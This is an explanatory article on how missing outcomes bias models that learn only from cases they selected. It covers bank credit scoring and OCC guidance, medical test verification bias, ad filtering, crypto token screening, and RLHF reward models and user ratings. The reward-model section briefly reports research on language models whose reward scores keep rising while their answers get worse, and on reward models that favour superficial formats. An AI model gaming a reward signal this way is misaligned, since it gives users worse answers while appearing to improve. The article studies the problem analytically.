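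The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. The guidance also covers models that banks buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

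One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its bulletin announcing the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew an older document specifically about credit scoring, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The 1997 document told bank managers that they must revalidate their models regularly, review reports on how the models and any overrides performed, and act when performance deteriorated. It also warned that examiners had found banks using models on groups of applicants or in areas "for which they were not developed" without checking that they worked there. The 2026 guidance says more generally that using a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty and may call for further analysis.

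The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's separate framework for examiners (2026) covers those, including their use in credit decisions, under the agency's new term for AI, "super intelligence". A footnote confirms that the April guidance still applies to other models, which would include an ordinary scorecard. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework, issued on November 4, doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks either.

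## Which other AI systems learn only from the cases they select?

Four features of lending make its missing outcomes hard to deal with:

1. The outcome appears only after the lender acts.
2. Wrong refusals stay hidden, while defaults expose wrong approvals.
3. Past decisions used information that is not on file, such as a loan officer's impression.
4. Outcomes come late, often a year or more after the decision.

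Bail and hiring decisions share most of these features. Other systems share only some of them:

| System | Outcome only after it acts | Wrong refusals hidden | Selection used information the model lacks | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | Yes | Yes | Often | A year or more |
| Tests for heart disease | Diagnosis yes, later heart attacks no | Partly | Yes | Weeks |
| Search ads, judged for relevance | No | No | Yes | No |
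| Trading in new crypto tokens | No | Not if someone records prices | Possibly | A day at most |
| Training a language model on automatic grades | No | Not if someone checks the grades | No | No |
| User ratings of a chatbot's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

### Patients whom doctors chose to test

When doctors give a definitive test to only some patients, researchers who evaluate a cheaper test on those patients alone will misjudge its accuracy. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analyzed this problem, called verification bias, in a 1983 paper.

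Suppose 1,000 patients take a cheap test, and 100 of them are ill. The test flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then order the definitive test for 90% of the patients it flagged and 10% of the others:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Flagged, with a definitive test | 72 | 81 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |
| Not flagged, with a definitive test | 2 | 81 |

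The cheap test catches 80% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy people, but among patients who also had the definitive test, it appears to catch 97% of the ill (72 of 74) and clear only half of the healthy. If doctors used only the cheap test's result to decide who got the definitive test, researchers can correct both figures by giving each definitively tested patient a weight of 1/0.9 if the cheap test was positive or 1/0.1 if it was negative, just as a lender gives more weight to unusual approvals. The correction fails if doctors also considered anything that wasn't recorded.

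Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) report in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that unrecorded reasons for testing can even reverse a model's ranking. They used data from visits to a hospital emergency department. Doctors examined the patient's heart arteries by catheterization within ten days after 2,437 visits. After another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, who would get a stent or bypass surgery.

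Among catheterized patients, the three models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers checked the predictions for untested patients against major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. For these patients, the models had AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers' explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets a catheterization only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Suppose doctors examine 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG, whatever their other signs. Among those with a normal ECG, they examine 90 of the 100 who are ill, because most of these have worrying symptoms, and 90 of the 900 who are not:

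| ECG | Patients | Ill | Ill among tested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1%) |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that those with a normal ECG are at higher risk. Among untested patients, those with a normal ECG are at lower risk. The doctors' knowledge therefore causes the model to rank the two groups of untested patients in the wrong order, whereas the loan officer's hunches made a model underestimate the risk of lending to one group of applicants.

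In a simulation of this mechanism, the AUC among untested patients was 0.378. Weighting patients by their chance of getting a test, estimated from the ECG alone, made no difference. Weighting them by their true chance, which also depended on symptoms, raised the AUC to 0.638. Training the model only on disease that an ECG can show worked equally well for ranking patients and didn't require knowing why doctors ordered tests.

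Tests on real data gave some support to this second remedy. The researchers trained more models on patients in Chongqing, all of whom had their arteries examined, and applied them to the untested emergency patients. Models trained on specific kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310.

Testing decisions may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers measured a different outcome as well as studying different patients. A cardiovascular event within 30 days can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. The unstable angina model had an AUC of only 0.402 for these events even among catheterized patients, so part of its failure comes from the change of outcome. Hospitals do have an advantage over lenders, because an untested patient who has a heart attack may come back, and the hospital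 then learns of some tests it wrongly refused.

A hospital loses this advantage if it records every untested patient as healthy. Chang and Wiens add that doctors test some groups less than others, as with women and heart disease. If 10% of men and 10% of women are ill, but doctors test 80% of the ill men and 40% of the ill women, the recorded disease rates will be 8% for men and 4% for women. A model trained on these records could recommend fewer tests for women, and their illnesses would continue to go unrecorded.

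### Ads that pass a filter

A search engine scores many more ads than it shows. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects calibration at Microsoft Ads, where they work. A model predicts the chance that an ad is relevant to a search. A filter then removes some ads, and the rest enter an auction that also uses the predictions. Before the filter, predictions differed from the actual share of relevant ads by an average of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points across score bands. After the filter, the same model's predictions differed by 7.8 to 8.1 points.

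The researchers split the average error after the filter into three parts:

Σ p × r + Σ (p′ − p) × r + Σ p′ × (r′ − r)

Here p is the share of ads in a score band, and r is the band's actual relevance minus its predicted relevance. p′ and r′ are the same quantities after the filter. The first sum is *inherited error*, which the model had from the start. The second is *composition shift*, which arises if the filter keeps more ads from bands where the model was already wrong. The third is *residual shift*, which arises if the ads that pass the filter differ in relevance from other ads with similar scores.

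Suppose half of all ads have a predicted relevance of 80% and an actual relevance of 78%, while the model is exactly right about the other half. After the filter, the first band makes up 90% of the ads, and only 70% of its ads are relevant. The table compares this example with the two regions in the study, in percentage points:

| | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
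| Example | −1.0 | −0.8 | −7.2 | −9.0 |
| Region 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| Region 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

Because of rounding, the regional figures don't add up exactly. In both regions, nearly all of the error is residual shift, so improving the model's calibration before the filter would have reduced the error only slightly.

A calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if the filter uses only the score, or if anything else it uses adds no information about relevance. This is essentially the condition that outcomes are missing at random. The ad system applies a score calibrated on all cases to the selected ones, while a lender applies a score calibrated on selected applicants to all of them, but the same condition determines whether calibration carries over. In the researchers' simulations with public advertising data, the error from selection was about ten times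 as large when the filter had information that the model lacked.

Somani and colleagues could calculate all three parts because they had relevance judgments even for ads that nobody saw. A lender can't do this for rejected applicants. A search engine that relied on clicks instead of these judgments would be in much the same position, since nobody can click on an ad it doesn't show.

The researchers recalibrated the scores using about 500,000 ads that had passed the filter. In a 20-day randomized test, the calibration error before the auction fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. Fewer ads appeared, users clicked on a larger share of them, and revenue didn't change significantly. But the correction changes which ads win, a mild case of performative prediction, so the researchers recommend refitting it periodically.

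### Tokens that keep trading

Some outcomes occur whether or not the system acts. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) describes a program that scans newly launched cryptocurrency tokens and rejects most of them. A rejected token keeps trading, so a second program can record its price. Kamat contrasts this with consumer credit.

Even so, only 48.55% of the 2,997 rejections, made over nine days in April 2026, have matching price records. According to a correction from October 2026, the gaps arose because the tracking program started after 731 of the rejections and kept only one record per token, so rejecting a token again ended the earlier follow-up. Coverage ranged from 33% to 72% depending on which rule had rejected the token, so comparing the rules on the available prices could be misleading. Better record-keeping would solve this problem, but it would not solve the problem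 for a lender.

The paper reports how many rejections have follow-up data, but not whether the program was right to reject those tokens. A rejected token's price is also an imperfect substitute for the missing outcome, because buying the token might have moved its price.

### Grading answers unlike the training data

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. Then they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People usually compare answers from an early version of the language model. As training changes the language model, the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones people compared, and its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

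Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift. They assume that the mix of answers changes but people's preferences between any two answers do not. They therefore retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair of answers the weight

w = (new probability of answer 1 × new probability of answer 2) / (old probability of answer 1 × old probability of answer 2)

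If the current language model is three times as likely as the old one to give each of the two answers in a pair, the pair counts nine times. A developer can calculate the probability of each answer exactly, and it is never zero, whereas a lender has to estimate its approval probabilities, some of which may be zero.

In practice the weights vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. On a summarization task, a small model trained with their method beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. A larger reward model, not a person, judged the summaries. The method also lets the language model move further from its starting version, which may explain much of the gain. In single test runs, allowing this extra movement alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method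 reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to its usefulness in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared automated judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the verdict-only judges produced better writing models. In another experiment, training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy worked better than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. A lender that chooses a scorecard by its AUC on approved applicants takes a similar risk.

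Another model judged which stories were better. It was also a verdict-only judge, so it may have been biased toward stories from models trained by that kind of judge. A second model chose the stories from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line, a fault that human readers would probably notice.

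*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found a difference between testing and training. Scores on its fixed test were a good predictor of how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, but training results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

A reward model can fail even if the language model hasn't changed. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that in a standard test, correct math answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from more than 95% to as low as 73%, apparently because the reward models had learned to score boxed answers higher.

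But a change in the answers doesn't always make a reward model inaccurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model for 100 steps and checked the reward for each of its 25,600 answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so training never led the model to answers that the reward model overrated on average. The run was short, and the researchers could check every reward because the questions had known answers.

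### Ratings from a few users

Once a language model is in use, people can rate only the answers they see, and they rate few of those. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant. The developers rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns in their conversations, or 0.6%.

The few ratings may also be unrepresentative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a system whose ratings implied a quality of 34%, while the corrected estimate was 83%. If 830 of 1,000 answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good answers and 9.5% of the bad ones, there will be about 8 positive ratings and 16 negative ones, so 34% will be positive. The share would be the same if only 340 answers were good and users rated good and bad answers equally often. The ratings alone can't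 show which is true, just as a lender's records can't show whether a loan officer's hunches were informative.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction on simulated ratings, treating scores from the language model GPT-4 as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough advance information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Without it, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. They say operators can get this information from their feedback logs. But the logs record only how many ratings of each kind arrived, and in the example above, the same mix of ratings fits two very different levels of quality.

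Other developers use signs of satisfaction that require no rating, such as a user copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the recorded signal as a product:

copied = liked × acted

Each term is 1 or 0, and "acted" is 1 if the user would copy an answer they liked. A lender's records would be similar if it counted rejected applicants as having repaid. The lender can look up whom it approved, but a chatbot's operator doesn't know which users would have copied a good answer.

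Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the casual replies they like. They then copy 40% of all factual answers and 1.6% of all casual replies. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would learn that people dislike casual conversation. Wang and colleagues jointly estimate the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that the user acts on it. They prove that their method removes the bias if these estimates are correct, but they tested it only on simulated feedback.

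Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of this feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### Where the comparison with lending fails

A developer can usually rerun a language model on a refused case. If a filter blocked an answer, the developer can generate it again and have someone grade it without showing it to the user. Ackermann and colleagues call new human comparisons costly and time-consuming, but unlike in lending, no one has to take on debt to provide them. A developer can also draw a random sample of refused cases and have every case in the sample graded.

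A rerun produces the missing answer but doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it. The developer can find out whether someone would follow bad advice or stop using the service only after the system acts.

A good answer is also harder to define than a repaid loan. A lender's definition of default is partly arbitrary, but two clerks who apply it to the same payment record should reach the same result, while two people may disagree about whether an answer is good. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer or frustrated by a correct one. People also want different things from an answer. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on preferences for different styles, and the best chose the preferred answer in only about 70% of pairs.

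A scorecard with six features in five bins each distinguishes 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of applicant, and a lender can look up which of them it has approved, but a developer also can't list everything people might ask a language model or every answer it might give. The probabilities in Ackermann and colleagues' weights are never zero, but an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance is unlikely to appear in any training set.

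Details that nobody would think to record can also matter. Wu and colleagues made changes such as adding quotation marks, introducing typos and rewording sentences. Across all their changes, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 86.6% to 65.9%. A lender can refuse to score an applicant if it has made too few loans to similar people, but to do the same, a developer would first have to decide which questions and answers count as similar.
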